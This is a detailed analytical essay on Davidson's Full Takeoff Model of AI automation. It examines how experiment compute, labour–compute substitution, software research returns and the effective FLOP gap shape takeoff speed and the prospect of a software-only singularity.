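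Such a survey could reveal the shares of the two inputs but little about ρ. With a compute share of 0.3 and no parallelization penalty, doubling labour multiplies research input by 1.62 if ρ is 0, 1.58 if it is −0.5 and 1.54 if it is −1. No manager could judge such small differences. Multiplying labour by 100 would multiply research input by 25 if ρ is 0 but only 3.3 if it is −1, and AI workers make an experiment of that size possible.

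In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much compute good experimental design can save. One AI model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100 chip, using up to 40 hours of chip time per attempt. They compared how quickly AI models and human experts reached the same score on eight unpublished AI research problems. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as fast as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03 times as fast.

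Better judgement therefore saved much compute between 2023 and 2026, which supports Davidson's claim that researchers' ability matters as well as their number. But most of that gain came from models catching up with human experts, and a bottleneck might appear only once models far surpass them. The test also favours AI, since its problems give quick, clear feedback on one chip. Two models slowed by roughly half on four problems when they couldn't see the scoring method, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant.

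Another part of Jaffe and Sherburn's work comes closer to measuring substitution. They made one model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran instead of waiting. It was then 1.38 times as compute-efficient, so it needed about 28% less chip time for the same score, but the total cost was 53% higher. The confidence interval is 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is consistent with no improvement. To estimate ρ, researchers would have to increase thinking by much larger factors and see whether the savings level off.

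Spending data are harder to interpret. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, but the agents had constant access to four groups of H100 chips and probably used them wastefully. METR also did not vary labour and compute separately. Cunningham and colleagues also report that the share of OpenAI's research compute that runs AI for coding grew 100-fold in six months. This shows that OpenAI found it worthwhile to devote a rapidly growing fraction of its chips to AI labour, but it does not give an elasticity of substitution without the initial share.

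### The range that remains

| Evidence | σ | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Individual manufacturing plants, Raval | 0.3 to 0.5 | −2.3 to −1 |
| Manufacturing as a whole, Oberfield and Raval | 0.5 to 0.7 | −1 to −0.43 |
| Research in the United States, Growiec and colleagues | 0.7 to 0.8 | −0.43 to −0.25 |
| AI laboratories, total research compute, Whitfill and Wu | 0.89 to 2.77 | −0.12 to 0.64 |
| AI laboratories, frontier experiments, Whitfill and Wu | about 0 | about −7 or lower |
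| Davidson's judgement in 2025 | 0.83 to 1 | −0.2 to 0 |

According to its summary, the Full Takeoff Model counts total physical compute, so the estimates for frontier experiments do not apply to it directly. For total compute, the most defensible range for ρ is about −0.4 to 0. The lower end comes from other kinds of research, and the history of AI favours values near 0. A positive ρ is possible, but its only direct support is the baseline estimate from four laboratories, which reversed when compute prices were calculated differently. If progress depends on experiments near the size of the largest training runs, and the model counted those instead, the data would also allow a ρ of −1 or lower.

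## Whether experiment compute limits automated research in the model

Once AI can do all the cognitive work in software research, better software lets the same chips run more AI workers, which then improve the software further. This feedback loop does not increase the number of chips available for experiments. Whether the supply of those chips limits automated research depends on how strong the loop is and how much of the research consists of running experiments.

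Davidson calls the loop a software-only singularity if software doubles faster and faster while physical compute stays fixed. If each doubling takes longer than the last, he calls it a software fizzle. Developers would keep buying chips, but holding compute fixed shows whether software could accelerate by itself.

### The condition without experiments

In an example from *Takeoff speeds report*, 1,000 AI researchers take a year to double the total amount of software research ever done. Research returns, r, are defined as the number of times software doubles when this total doubles. If r is 1, the same chips can now run 2,000 researchers. Doubling the total again takes twice as much work, so it takes another year. If r is above 1, the chips can run more than 2,000 researchers, and the second doubling takes less than a year.

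The algebra is short. Let A be the level of software and R the cumulative research. With fixed chips, the AI workforce is proportional to A, and A is proportional to R^r. Each year's research is therefore also proportional to R^r, and

growth rate of R ∝ R^r / R = R^(r−1)

Growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. With a parallelization penalty, the condition for growth to speed up becomes r × λ > 1. Davidson's value of 1.25 for software is already the product r × λ.

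### The condition with experiments

Experiments weaken the loop because better software multiplies only the AI workers. In the Cobb–Douglas form, where experiments have a fixed share α of the research, a doubling of software raises research input by a factor of 2^(1−α) instead of 2. The growth rate of R is then proportional to R^((1−α)r − 1), so a software-only singularity requires

(1−α) × r > 1

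If r is 1.25, Davidson's best guess, the loop sustains itself only if α is below 0.2. If r is 2.5, α needs to be below only 0.6. An α of 0.3, the share Davidson gave to equipment in hardware research, would therefore prevent a software-only singularity at his best guess for r.

Each software doubling takes 2^(1/r − (1−α)) times as long as the one before:

| r | No experiment term | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
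| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.46 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 1.07 |
| 2.5 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

The pace of software progress changes only gradually around the threshold. With r at 1.25 and α at 0.3, each doubling of software efficiency takes 7% longer than the last. If the first took a month, ten doublings would take 14 months, and software would still become a thousand times more efficient. Without the experiment term, the ten doublings would take six months.

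Davidson made a similar point about fizzles. With r at 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, but if the fastest doubling took a week, software would still improve another 16-fold over the next 30 weeks. Conversely, no value of r can make a doubling take less than half as long as the one before, because the workforce has only doubled in the meantime.

The condition assumes that better algorithms do not reduce the compute each experiment needs. If they reduce it in proportion to the improvement in software, experiment compute grows along with software, α drops out of the condition, and r again only has to exceed 1. Davidson thought this plausible for changes that let the same AI run on fewer chips. Each doubling of efficiency then halves the compute per experiment, so the total compute needed stays constant even if the next doubling takes twice as many experiments. Making AI more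 capable is different, since experiments on more capable models may need more compute.

### Why a tighter bottleneck makes acceleration temporary

If the substitution parameter ρ is below 0, experiments account for a growing share of the research as AI workers multiply. The condition keeps its form, but the fixed α gives way to the current share, s:

(1−s) × r > 1

As s approaches 1, the left side approaches 0, so any acceleration eventually ends. If s starts at 0.3 and r is 2.5, acceleration lasts until s reaches 0.6. This happens once the labour available for each unit of experiment compute has risen about 525-fold if ρ is −0.2, or 23-fold if ρ is −0.4.

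In Davidson's essay for Forethought, a ρ of −0.2 with equal weights caps the pace of research at about 30 times today's.

At this maximum pace, software would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. If human researchers add 20% a year to the stock of past research, a workforce 32 times as productive adds 640% of the original stock every year. With r at 1.25, software improves 12-fold in the first year, 2.2-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third.

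To keep up a steady percentage rate, researchers need more chips. In the long run,

g(software) = r × g(experiment compute)

If physical compute grows at 40% a year and r is 1.25, software growth settles at 50% a year when ρ is negative. In the Cobb–Douglas form with α at 0.3, it would instead climb towards 400% a year, even though that case also fails the test for a software-only singularity. Software growth depends on physical compute in both forms, but much more strongly when ρ is negative.

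### How Davidson estimated software returns

Davidson calculated r from a single pair of rates. The compute needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, fell at a continuous rate of 52% a year, while spending on computer vision research grew at about 20% a year. Dividing the first by the second gives 2.6, which Davidson rounded to 2.5.

Davidson then halved it to 1.25, following Cotra's treatment of software in Bio Anchors. Cotra had argued that "researchers have strong feedback loops on ImageNet" and would make slower progress on something nobody had built before. Davidson also suspected that people measure progress mainly in the fields where it is fastest. But he saw a reason to adjust upward too, because some new algorithms save more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

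Whether the loop can withstand a large experiment share or barely sustains itself therefore depends on a judgement about how well ImageNet represents AI in general. Davidson's random runs sample r from 0.8 to 5. At 0.8 the loop dies out even if experiments make up none of the research, and at 5 it sustains itself even if they make up nearly 80%. Using 2.5 as the central value would bring full automation forward by about three years.

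The estimate of r also depends on which field is used to measure research effort. Dividing the ImageNet figure by the faster growth of research on language processing or graphs gives an r of 1.4 or 1.2 before any halving, although this mixes progress in one field with effort in another. But cumulative research probably grew more slowly than yearly research in this period, which would make the true r higher.

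The simulation also lowers r by a constant amount for each tenfold improvement in software, so that r reaches 0 at the physical limits of software. If software started ten orders of magnitude from those limits with r at 1.25, r would fall to 1 after a hundredfold improvement. Elsewhere in the report, Davidson guessed that r would fall by a third before full automation, which would take it from 1.25 to 0.83. The best-guess settings may therefore produce no software-only singularity even if experiments require no compute.

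### Experiment compute grew too

Davidson himself raised the objection that researchers working on ImageNet also had more chips every year. If holding experiment compute constant would have halved their progress, he wrote, an estimate of 2.9 for r should fall to 1.45.

Counting experiment compute as a research input requires two corrections to r. First, with compute included, research input grew faster than the number of researchers, so the same progress implies a lower r. Second, the condition multiplies this lower r by 1−α, because experiment compute stops growing when the chips are fixed.

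The following hypothetical calculation assumes a share of 0.3 for experiments, a ρ of 0, and experiment compute growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year.

| Step | Experiments left out | Experiments counted |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of research input | 20% | 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 20% = 44% |
| r, from 52% growth in efficiency | 2.6 | 1.18 |
| (1−α) × r, which must exceed 1 | 2.6 | 0.83 |
| The same after Davidson's halving | 1.3 | 0.41 |

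The loop passes the test comfortably on the ImageNet data but fails it once the calculation includes experiment compute. Before the halving, the loop sustains itself if experiment compute grew at less than about 75% a year. The halving lowers that limit to 14%. The rough estimate of a 100-million-fold increase in the 13 years after AlexNet implies a rate of about 140%, above both limits.

However, total FLOP may be the wrong measure, because the number of experiments near the size of the largest models may hardly have grown. If the number of useful experiments did not grow at all, r rises to 3.7, and multiplying by 0.7 brings the result back to 2.6. The objection then no longer applies, because researchers would have made their past progress with a fixed supply of experiments, just as they would during a software-only singularity.

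Counting frontier experiments makes past researchers look more productive, which raises r, but Whitfill and Wu's estimates suggest that labour is a poor substitute for such experiments. Any acceleration would then start from a stronger feedback loop but end sooner. Counting total FLOP gives a weaker feedback loop but more room for AI labour to replace chips. Combining the high r from the first measure with the easy substitution from the second will overstate the chance of a long software-only singularity.

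### Davidson's 65%

Davidson put the probability of at least a temporary software-only singularity at about 65%, an estimate that did not simply use the 1.25 from the simulation. In an appendix, he defined software as useful cognitive output per FLOP, so making AI smarter counts as well as reducing the compute it needs to run.

He first considered only gains in runtime efficiency. The compute needed to run an image classifier as good as AlexNet fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, which gave him an r of 2.9. He lowered this to 2.2 because research on ImageNet had probably grown faster than research on computer vision as a whole, and to 1.7 because some of the gain may have come from researchers caring about efficiency for the first time. He then lowered it to 1.1 to account for approaching physical limits, and so gave even odds to a loop based on efficiency alone.

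A survey of algorithms from across computer science gave similar results. It implied an r of 1.6 for problems with a billion data points and 0.9 for problems with a million. Davidson knew of no principled way to choose the problem size, but he expected the larger size to be more relevant to advanced AI.

Davidson raised his probability to 85% and his estimate of r to about 3 when he included improvements in ability. In experiments on the board game Hex, training with ten times as much compute let an AI achieve the same result with a fifteenth of the compute during play. Better training methods should therefore let the same chips do more, in addition to any savings in the compute needed to run the AI. Davidson also extrapolated from human brains to suggest that a brain twice as large would be eight times as productive. If AI scaled that well, an r of about 0.3 for the efficiency of its learning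 algorithm would be enough.

Davidson then considered experiments, and lowered his estimate of r from 3 to 2 and his probability from 85% to 70%. He now expected the acceleration to last for two or three orders of magnitude of improvement instead of five. He took off the last five percentage points because researchers might need larger computers to discover better algorithms.

In the Cobb–Douglas condition, an experiment share of one third has the same effect as cutting r from 3 to 2. This changes the probability by only 15 points because an r of 3 is so far above the threshold. At the simulation's value of 1.25, the same proportional reduction would bring r down to 0.83 and end the loop. Most of the margin above the threshold at an r of 3 comes from the gains in ability, for which the evidence is a board game, correlations between brain size and IQ, and a comparison of software with hardware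 progress that Davidson called "extremely hacky".

### Before full automation

In a default run, a shortage of experiment compute would have much less effect than these fixed-chip calculations suggest. Physical compute keeps growing throughout takeoff, and AI speeds up both hardware and software research. According to Coefficient Giving's edition of the summary, the median doubling time for FLOP per dollar across Davidson's random runs falls from 2.7 years, five years before full automation, to 0.3 years, one year before. However, new chips take time to replace old ones.

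The remaining human tasks also limit cognitive labour during most of takeoff. Under Davidson's settings, automating half of the tasks raises cognitive labour at most eightfold. If experiment compute has grown fourfold by then, labour per unit of experiment compute has at most doubled. With α at 0.3 and ρ at 0, research is at most 19% slower than if experiment compute had kept pace with labour. At 90% automation, cognitive labour could have grown 1,000-fold. If experiment compute had grown tenfold, research would go a quarter as fast as if it had kept pace.

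A slowdown this late adds little to takeoff time. In the toy calculation where progress speeds up as the remaining distance shrinks, the last tenth of automation takes less than 2% of the time. If that part were four times slower, a five-year takeoff would take about three months longer. If experiments instead halved the speed of progress from 50% automation onwards, takeoff would take about two years longer.

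The takeoff period ends when AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks, so nothing that happens afterwards affects the headline figure. Experiments could therefore still tightly limit later progress even if the model's takeoff time is short. In Open Philanthropy's edition of the summary, Davidson says he focused on the transition to full automation because he thought a fast takeoff was most likely to arise there.

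Davidson reported that software almost always doubles in less than six months by the time the simulation reaches full automation, with or without a software-only singularity. But he added in the footnote with this result that the simulation omits bottlenecks from experiments.

### The year after full automation

Davidson expected AI to go from human level at every cognitive task to far beyond it in less than a year, unless people deliberately slowed down. His main reason was that AI would increase the cognitive labour in software research more than tenfold. Software was already doubling about once a year through human effort, so he concluded that the first doubling after full automation would take a month or less.

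A rough calculation in the full report supports this. Davidson guessed that 20,000 good researchers were doubling software every two years, which makes 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. He allowed for this to rise a hundredfold, to 4 million, by the time of full automation. If a training run of 1e32 2020-FLOP takes four months, a tenth of the same chips could afterwards run about 100 million AI researchers. They would finish the work in about two weeks, though Davidson gave the figure as roughly a month.

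If the hundredfold increase comes from a hundredfold increase in research effort, the field is by then doing the work of 2 million people. The AI workforce is therefore 50 times as large as the effort it replaces. The table shows how much software would improve in the following year if experiment compute stayed fixed. The calculation keeps r at 1.25 and uses a share of 0.3 for experiments just before the AI workforce takes over.

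| Treatment of experiments | Research pace at the start | Improvement in software after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 50 times | no limit, in less than four months |
| ρ = 0 | 15 times | about 70 times |
| ρ = −0.2 | 11 times | about 12 times |
| ρ = −0.4 | 7.5 times | about 5 times |

The limitless growth in the first row is an artefact of the maths, because r would fall as software approached its physical limits. The results in the other rows, which cover the most defensible range for ρ, differ by a factor of 14. Experiment compute therefore affects growth in the year after full automation far more than it affects takeoff time.

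Hardware growth was another reason Davidson expected superintelligence within a year even if experiments were slow. AI would have been designing chips and speeding up factories for years by then, so physical compute might be growing very fast. He also thought researchers could rely less on large experiments by testing ideas on small models, reasoning from first principles or predicting the result of a training run from its first hundred steps.

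A 70-fold improvement might well be enough. A fivefold improvement is less convincing, since GPT-3's training run used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2's. Faster chip production could make up the difference, but the forecast would then depend on hardware as well as software. Davidson wrote that the forecast could also fail if software progress had become much harder by then, or if AI took so little compute to train that there were too few chips to run a large workforce.

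### The case for an earlier limit

Experiments could become a serious constraint well before AI automates the last tasks. With ρ at −0.2 and r at 2.5, acceleration ends once labour per unit of experiment compute has risen 525-fold from the ratio at which experiments make up 30% of research. If that starting ratio was typical of human laboratories, part of the rise happens during takeoff as the AI workforce grows. A laboratory that reaches full automation at 1,000 times the starting ratio has already passed the limit, so its software would improve quickly at first but would not accelerate on fixed chips.

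Forethought's 2025 study *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing, which favours a software-only singularity. It also identifies two major obstacles: the fixed supply of compute for experiments and the months it could take to train each new generation of AI.

The second obstacle applies to Davidson's own example, where a training run lasts four months but software doubles in a month or less. Developers could train only three generations in sequence each year. Between runs, the AI workers could still benefit from changes that need no retraining, such as ways to run a model with less compute. But improvements to the training method would not make the workers smarter until the next run ended. Shorter runs would reduce this delay, though they might produce weaker models.

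Some past progress may also have depended on larger computers in a way that counting experiments doesn't measure. Paul Christiano suggested that much of it came from adapting algorithms to new amounts of compute. In Davidson's illustration, one algorithm scores 100 on a small computer and 110 on one ten times as fast, while a second scores 105 and 200. Researchers with only the small computer would see little reason to switch to the second algorithm.

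Christiano and Carl Shulman commissioned a test of this idea with chess programs. At an older level of computing power, a program from 2021 needed about a hundredth of the compute to match one from 1998. At a newer level it needed about a five-hundredth, which suggests that the 2021 program was better suited to fast hardware. But its lead in Elo points (the usual rating of chess strength) fell from about 1,000 at the older level to about 800 at the newer one, so the test only partly supports the idea.

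A laboratory midway through takeoff could hit several of these limits at once, just as its largest training runs grow and tests at that scale need more compute. If useful tests have to be large, the constraint could apply while people still do many of the tasks, and the slowdown would then be closer to two years than three months. Davidson's expectation of a late and mild constraint is more plausible if small models can answer most questions.

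The pace of progress at real laboratories is weak evidence about which view is right, because compute grows while AI takes over research. Even a large acceleration would be consistent with a negative ρ, because in the model research can speed up for a while before the limit applies. Steady progress would not prove that experiments were the constraint if people still had to direct most of the work.

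## Which settings produce a fast takeoff

Takeoff in the Full Takeoff Model can last from a few months to several decades, depending on the settings. Davidson and Epoch explored this range with a Monte Carlo analysis, running the simulation 10,000 times with randomly drawn parameters. They also varied the parameters one at a time, and others have since published their own runs from the playground.

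### How Davidson and Epoch drew the parameters

Davidson gave nearly every parameter a conservative value that slows takeoff, a best guess, and an aggressive value that speeds it up. According to Open Philanthropy's edition of the summary, half of the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and the other half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half, the draws are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 2 and 4.

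The best guess is therefore the median draw, but the range above it can be much wider than the range below. For example, the returns to software research, r, range from 0.8 to 5, with a best guess of 1.25. A quarter of the draws exceed 2.5, twice the best guess, but none is below about two thirds of it.

If r already includes the parallelization penalty, it is above 1 in 75% of these draws, so software can keep accelerating on fixed chips when experiments take no compute. If experiments had a share of 0.3 and ρ were 0, r would have to exceed 1.43, which it does in only 45% of the draws.

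For the training requirement, Davidson instead used the Bio Anchors distribution and multiplied every value in it by ten. He also lowered from 10% to 4% the probability that training would take more compute than evolution used.

Davidson imposed a strong correlation between the draws for the growth rates of different kinds of AI investment, so a run with fast-growing software research usually has fast-growing hardware research too. He imposed medium correlations between a high training requirement and a wide effective FLOP gap, and between a low training requirement and fast investment growth. He suspected that he had made the correlations too strong, which would exaggerate the extreme results. But no parameter can fall outside the range between its conservative and aggressive values, which makes extreme results rarer.

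Some combinations of settings don't fit the world as it was when Davidson wrote. If full automation takes little compute and the gap is wide, AI should already have been doing a large part of the economy's work. The simulation therefore redrew the parameters whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. It kept only the training requirement, because Bio Anchors had already allowed for the limits of existing AI.

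The code shows how tightly this rule restricts the gap. With T for the compute that full automation takes and G for the gap, it sets the compute for each level of automation as follows:

| Tasks AI can do | Effective compute needed | In the best-guess settings |
|---|---|---|
| First tasks | T / G^(10.5/7) | 1e30 |
| 5% | T / G^(9.5/7) | 4e30 |
| 10% | T / G^(8.5/7) | 1e31 |
| 20% | T / G | 1e32 |
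| 50% | T / G^(4/7) | 5e33 |
| 100% | T | 1e36 |

Interpolating between the first two rows puts 1% automation at about T / G^1.47. The largest training run in 2022 used about 3e24 FLOP, so the gap can be at most 7.8 orders of magnitude in a simulation with T at 1e36, 3.7 with T at 1e30, and 2.4 with T at 1e28. The limit on research automation may tighten this further. Simulations in which AI is easy to build therefore have narrow gaps, and the median gap falls from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

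### Takeoff times

Davidson and Epoch repeated the analysis with a median training requirement of about 1e31 2020-FLOP instead of 1e36. The table gives takeoff times in years. "Economy" is the time from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks in general, and "research" is the same time for tasks in software and hardware research.

| Percentile | Economy | Research | Economy, lower requirement | Research, lower requirement |
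|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| 99th | 28 | 30.7 | 20 | 24.2 |

These figures cover only runs that reach full automation before 2100, and at least a tenth of the runs in the main analysis do not. The summary's text gives 11 years for the 90th percentile, but its tables give 12.5. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a longer median takeoff than the summary does, and its median date for full automation, 2045, is two years later.

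The median takeoff is shorter than the five years of the best-guess run, partly because the narrower gaps reduce it to about four years. The remaining year of the difference comes from runs in which AI research is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

This second effect is especially strong among the fastest takeoffs. By interpolation, about 15% of the main runs go from 20% to 100% automation of the economy in under a year, but only about 2% go from 20% to 100% automation of research that quickly. In many of the fastest runs, AI does most AI research before it can do 20% of the economy's work. The acceleration in these runs starts before that 20% mark, so the measured takeoff leaves out part of it.

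Lowering the training requirement has little effect on the fastest takeoffs when takeoff is measured in research rather than the whole economy. The 10th percentile for research rises from 1.6 to 1.7 years, while the one for the economy falls from 0.8 to 0.5. A short takeoff in the headline economic measure is therefore weak evidence that automated research itself suddenly speeds up.

Davidson adjusted the Monte Carlo results to reach his own forecast. He added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly because AI might improve in a sudden jump that the model cannot represent. He put the probability of a substantial jump around the human range at about 6%. He also expected takeoff to last about 30% longer in general, because it takes time to collect data, put AI to use and move people to new work. His estimates of takeoff length were 0.3 years at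 the 10th percentile, 3 at the median and 20 at the 90th.

### One parameter at a time

From the sensitivity test, Davidson concluded that these seven parameters matter most for takeoff time, in descending order:

1. The training requirement for AI that can do every cognitive task.
2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. The parallelization penalty.
4. Research returns for software.
5. How much easier research is to automate than the rest of the economy.
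6. How much unautomated cognitive tasks hold back research.
7. How far longer thinking time can replace training compute.

This list includes neither the share of research that consists of experiments nor the ease of replacing compute with labour. Their exact ranks, and how many years each changes takeoff by, are unconfirmed. A low rank would be unsurprising even if experiments mattered a great deal later on, because scarce experiment compute slows progress in the model mostly near the end of takeoff and afterwards. If the released model has no term for experiments, the test could not have ranked them at all.

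*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* adds some evidence that the draft model lacked such a term. The reviewer agreed that Davidson might usefully "model the importance of computational experiments to software R&D", which would be an odd suggestion if the model already did so. The reviewer also suggested that the omission might not matter much, because researchers can often predict how a new design will perform at full scale from tests with orders of magnitude less compute, and the compute these tests need might stay constant while the largest training runs keep growing.

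Epoch AI itself calls the sensitivity analysis "superficial". The analysis varies one parameter while holding the others fixed, so it leaves out correlations between parameters and the redrawing of implausible combinations. The reviewer proposed calculating how strongly each parameter correlates with takeoff time across the Monte Carlo runs. This would describe the runs better but would not isolate each parameter's effect. For example, fast investment growth might correlate with short takeoffs partly because it tends to accompany a low training requirement.

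### Takeoffs shorter than a year

Davidson attributed most takeoffs of under a year to a narrow gap combined with room to put many more of the world's chips into one training run. The other main cause he named was that AI had already largely automated research when the measured takeoff began. A low training requirement makes the first combination more likely because it limits how wide the gap can be. Also, if capable AI comes early, the largest training run still uses only a small fraction of the world's chips.

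Suppose the gap is a factor of 100, and the largest run uses 0.1% of the world's yearly compute when AI can first do 20% of tasks. Developers could cross the whole gap without any new research by raising that share to Davidson's ceiling of 10%. Gathering the chips would take them a little over four years if they tripled the share every year, the rate assumed in the summary after wake up.

Better algorithms, better hardware and new chips also raise effective compute. In Davidson's toy model, they add a total of about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 2.5, when AI does none of the research. Together with the tripling, this closes the gap in 2.3 years, and reallocated chips account for slightly more than half of the gap.

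The next table shows how quickly developers could cross the same gap if they moved chips faster or if automation tripled the speed of all other progress.

| Yearly increase in the training share | Time without automation | Part of the gap crossed by reallocation | Time if other progress is three times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.3 years | 54% | 1.2 years |
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 71% | 0.9 years |
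| 30 times | 1.1 years | 79% | 0.7 years |

A gap of only one order of magnitude would halve the times in the table, but at the summary's pace of reallocation, the slowest case without automation would still take 1.1 years. The model's shortest takeoffs therefore probably combine a very narrow gap with fast investment growth, automated research or both.

Reallocating chips requires no discoveries, so it does not depend on abundant experiment compute, though engineers may need to do some testing to get a much larger training run to work. Automated research depends on experiments far more. If a shortage of chips for experiments reduced the speed-up in the last column from threefold to twofold, takeoff would lengthen from 1.2 years to 1.6 in the first row, but only from 0.7 to 0.9 in the last.

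The two routes can also conflict, because a developer that moves chips into its largest training run may have to take them from experiments. The model also leaves out the growing amount of compute needed for tests that must scale with the largest run, so its takeoffs may be too fast when they rely on both rapid reallocation and rapid research.

A narrow gap, by contrast, reduces the total progress needed, whatever the source of that progress. Davidson's strongest case for a fast takeoff is that automating only part of a job is difficult, and that comparing human brains, he thought, might imply a gap of only about one order of magnitude. The brain comparison treats ability as a single scale, which led him to estimate takeoffs of about six months to two years, but AI's uneven abilities count against that estimate.

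### Fast takeoff and early full automation

A setting that shortens takeoff can also delay full automation. Suppose full automation takes 1e36 2020-FLOP. AI reaches 20% automation at 1e32 if the gap between 20% and full automation is four orders of magnitude, but only at 1e34 if the gap is two. The narrower gap shortens takeoff, but AI starts helping with research later, which delays full automation. In Davidson's runs, narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delayed full automation by about three.

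The result reverses if full automation is easier than expected and the gap is narrow for that reason. If AI still reaches 20% at 1e32 but full automation needs only 1e34, takeoff is shorter and full automation comes earlier. A lower training requirement had both effects in the second Monte Carlo analysis, where the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2034.

Davidson concluded from the model that, for a given training requirement, a slower takeoff means earlier full automation. He also concluded that a takeoff of more than ten years is unlikely unless full automation is very hard, with a training requirement of at least about 1e38 2020-FLOP.

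One critic replied that these lessons hold only if the other settings stay the same, and in reality they might not. Evidence that firms struggle to adopt AI would suggest both that the gap is wider and that the remaining human tasks hold back research more. Takeoff could then be slower and full automation later. Similarly, if the hardest tasks turned out to need data that nobody had, investors might lose interest, and takeoff could last more than ten years even with a modest training requirement. The Monte Carlo correlations reflect some connections of this kind, but the sensitivity test does not.

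### Published runs from the playground

People who have tried other settings have published several results. The table gives the changes they made to the best-guess settings.

| Changed settings | Result |
|---|---|
| Training requirement from 1e36 to 1e39, gap from 1e4 to 1e7 | Wake up 2.4 years earlier, takeoff of 8.6 years |
| Training requirement from 1e36 to 1e32, gap from 1e4 to about 1 | Wake up 3 years later, full automation just over a year earlier, takeoff of just over nine months |
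| Gap from 1e4 to 1e7, labour substitution in research from −0.5 to −1.25, no tradeoff between training and thinking time | Slower takeoff and later full automation (no dates given) |
| Faster growth of training runs and research inputs | Full automation in late 2034 instead of 2040 |
| Training requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 | Full automation in 2032 instead of 2040 |
| Both of the last two changes | Full automation in late 2028 |

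The first result is surprising, since making full automation a thousand times harder should not make AI useful sooner. Both versions reach 20% automation at 1e32 2020-FLOP, but the code spreads out the compute requirements of easier tasks in proportion to the gap, so a wider gap lowers them. The 6% automation that triggers wake up therefore takes about 5e30 2020-FLOP in the best-guess settings and only 5e29 after the change.

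The critic who found this edited the code so that the compute needed for the easiest tasks no longer depends on the gap. With the same inputs, wake up did not change and takeoff lasted 11 years instead of 8.6. Davidson objected that tasks bunched above 20% would probably be bunched below it too. This reasonably supports some link between the two, but not this exact formula. Davidson also expected the distance from 1% to 20% automation to be at least roughly as large as that from 20% to 100%, but the code makes it only about half as large. According to the critic, correcting this would bring full automation forward by a little over two years.

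The third run is the only one in the table that changes a substitution setting. The setting's default value of −0.5 matches Davidson's best guess for how much unautomated cognitive tasks hold back research. At −1.25, automating half of the tasks could raise cognitive labour at most 3.5-fold, compared with eightfold at −0.5. The run also changes two other settings, so it does not show how much of the delay comes from substitution.

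Another commentator reported, without giving exact values, that setting labour substitution "close to zero" removed the sudden acceleration. This conflicts with the CES function, in which moving ρ from −0.5 towards zero makes automation more powerful. The commentator may have misread the scale, or the playground may handle values near zero badly. The commentator also found no sudden acceleration when labour substitution and the parallelization penalty were at their best guesses and all other parameters were at their conservative values. Several moderately cautious settings can therefore prevent a fast takeoff together, even if none of them is extreme.

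The fourth run comes closest to changing experiment compute. A forecaster updated the playground in early 2025 and set both the labour and the compute used in software research to grow at a rate of 1.4 a year. The playground's label for the compute setting does not distinguish compute for experiments from compute for AI workers. Because labour and compute grow at the same rate, the run does not test whether a shortage of compute would slow research.

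The run may also be more aggressive than its author intended. The author read 1.4 as growth of 140% a year, or a factor of 2.4. But Davidson's rates are continuous, and the playground's default of 1.1 for the share of chips used in training matches the summary's threefold yearly growth only if it is read that way. If 1.4 is also continuous, research inputs grow fourfold a year, and the run reaches full automation in late 2034, earlier than it would under the trends the author wanted to represent.

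These runs show that the training requirement and the gap strongly affect the results. None of them changes only the share of experiments in research, or only the ease of replacing compute with labour, so they don't test the influence of experiment compute.

The playground's date for full automation, 2040, is also earlier than the summary's, 2044. This is probably because the playground includes the tradeoff between training compute and thinking time, which Davidson estimated would bring full automation forward by about five years. The tradeoff was turned off in the version the reviewer saw, and the reviewer urged Davidson to turn it on. It was probably on by the time of the third run, because the person who did that run had to remove it.

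### Disputes over the settings

The gap strongly affects takeoff time, and the reviewer's sharpest criticism was of the evidence for it. The gap should measure the distance between the easiest and hardest tasks for AI, and progress within a single field is weak evidence of that distance. An AI may take a long time to go from beginner to champion at Go, for example, but only the very best players earn a living from the game. Even a quick rise through one field would not show how much harder the next field is.

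The reviewer thought comparisons between fields were more relevant. Language models seemed likely to need about four orders of magnitude less compute to solve some of their benchmarks than to solve others. Systems that learn by trial and error sometimes needed about four orders of magnitude more compute than language models of similar size. If the hardest tasks in the economy need trial-and-error training, the two differences together could produce a gap of more than eight orders of magnitude. The reviewer also argued that Davidson should treat such figures, and those from brain size, as minimums and use the largest, instead of averaging them into a best guess of four orders of magnitude.

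A wider gap would lengthen takeoff, but the same reviewer believed that the model underestimates software progress. In one study, the advantage of transformers, the design behind modern language models, over LSTMs, an older design, grew with the amount of training compute. Extrapolating from 1e24 to 1e36 FLOP as if this advantage were constant would underestimate it about 150-fold. Three further advances of this kind would increase the error to a factor of several million. This is speculative, since one comparison between two designs may not hold over twelve orders of magnitude. But if it does, full automation would take far less compute than the default settings imply.

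The reviewer thought takeoff had a good chance of being faster than Davidson predicted, because a new technique for reasoning might suddenly bring about full automation. If progress was as gradual as in the model, the reviewer expected a slower takeoff because of the wider gap.

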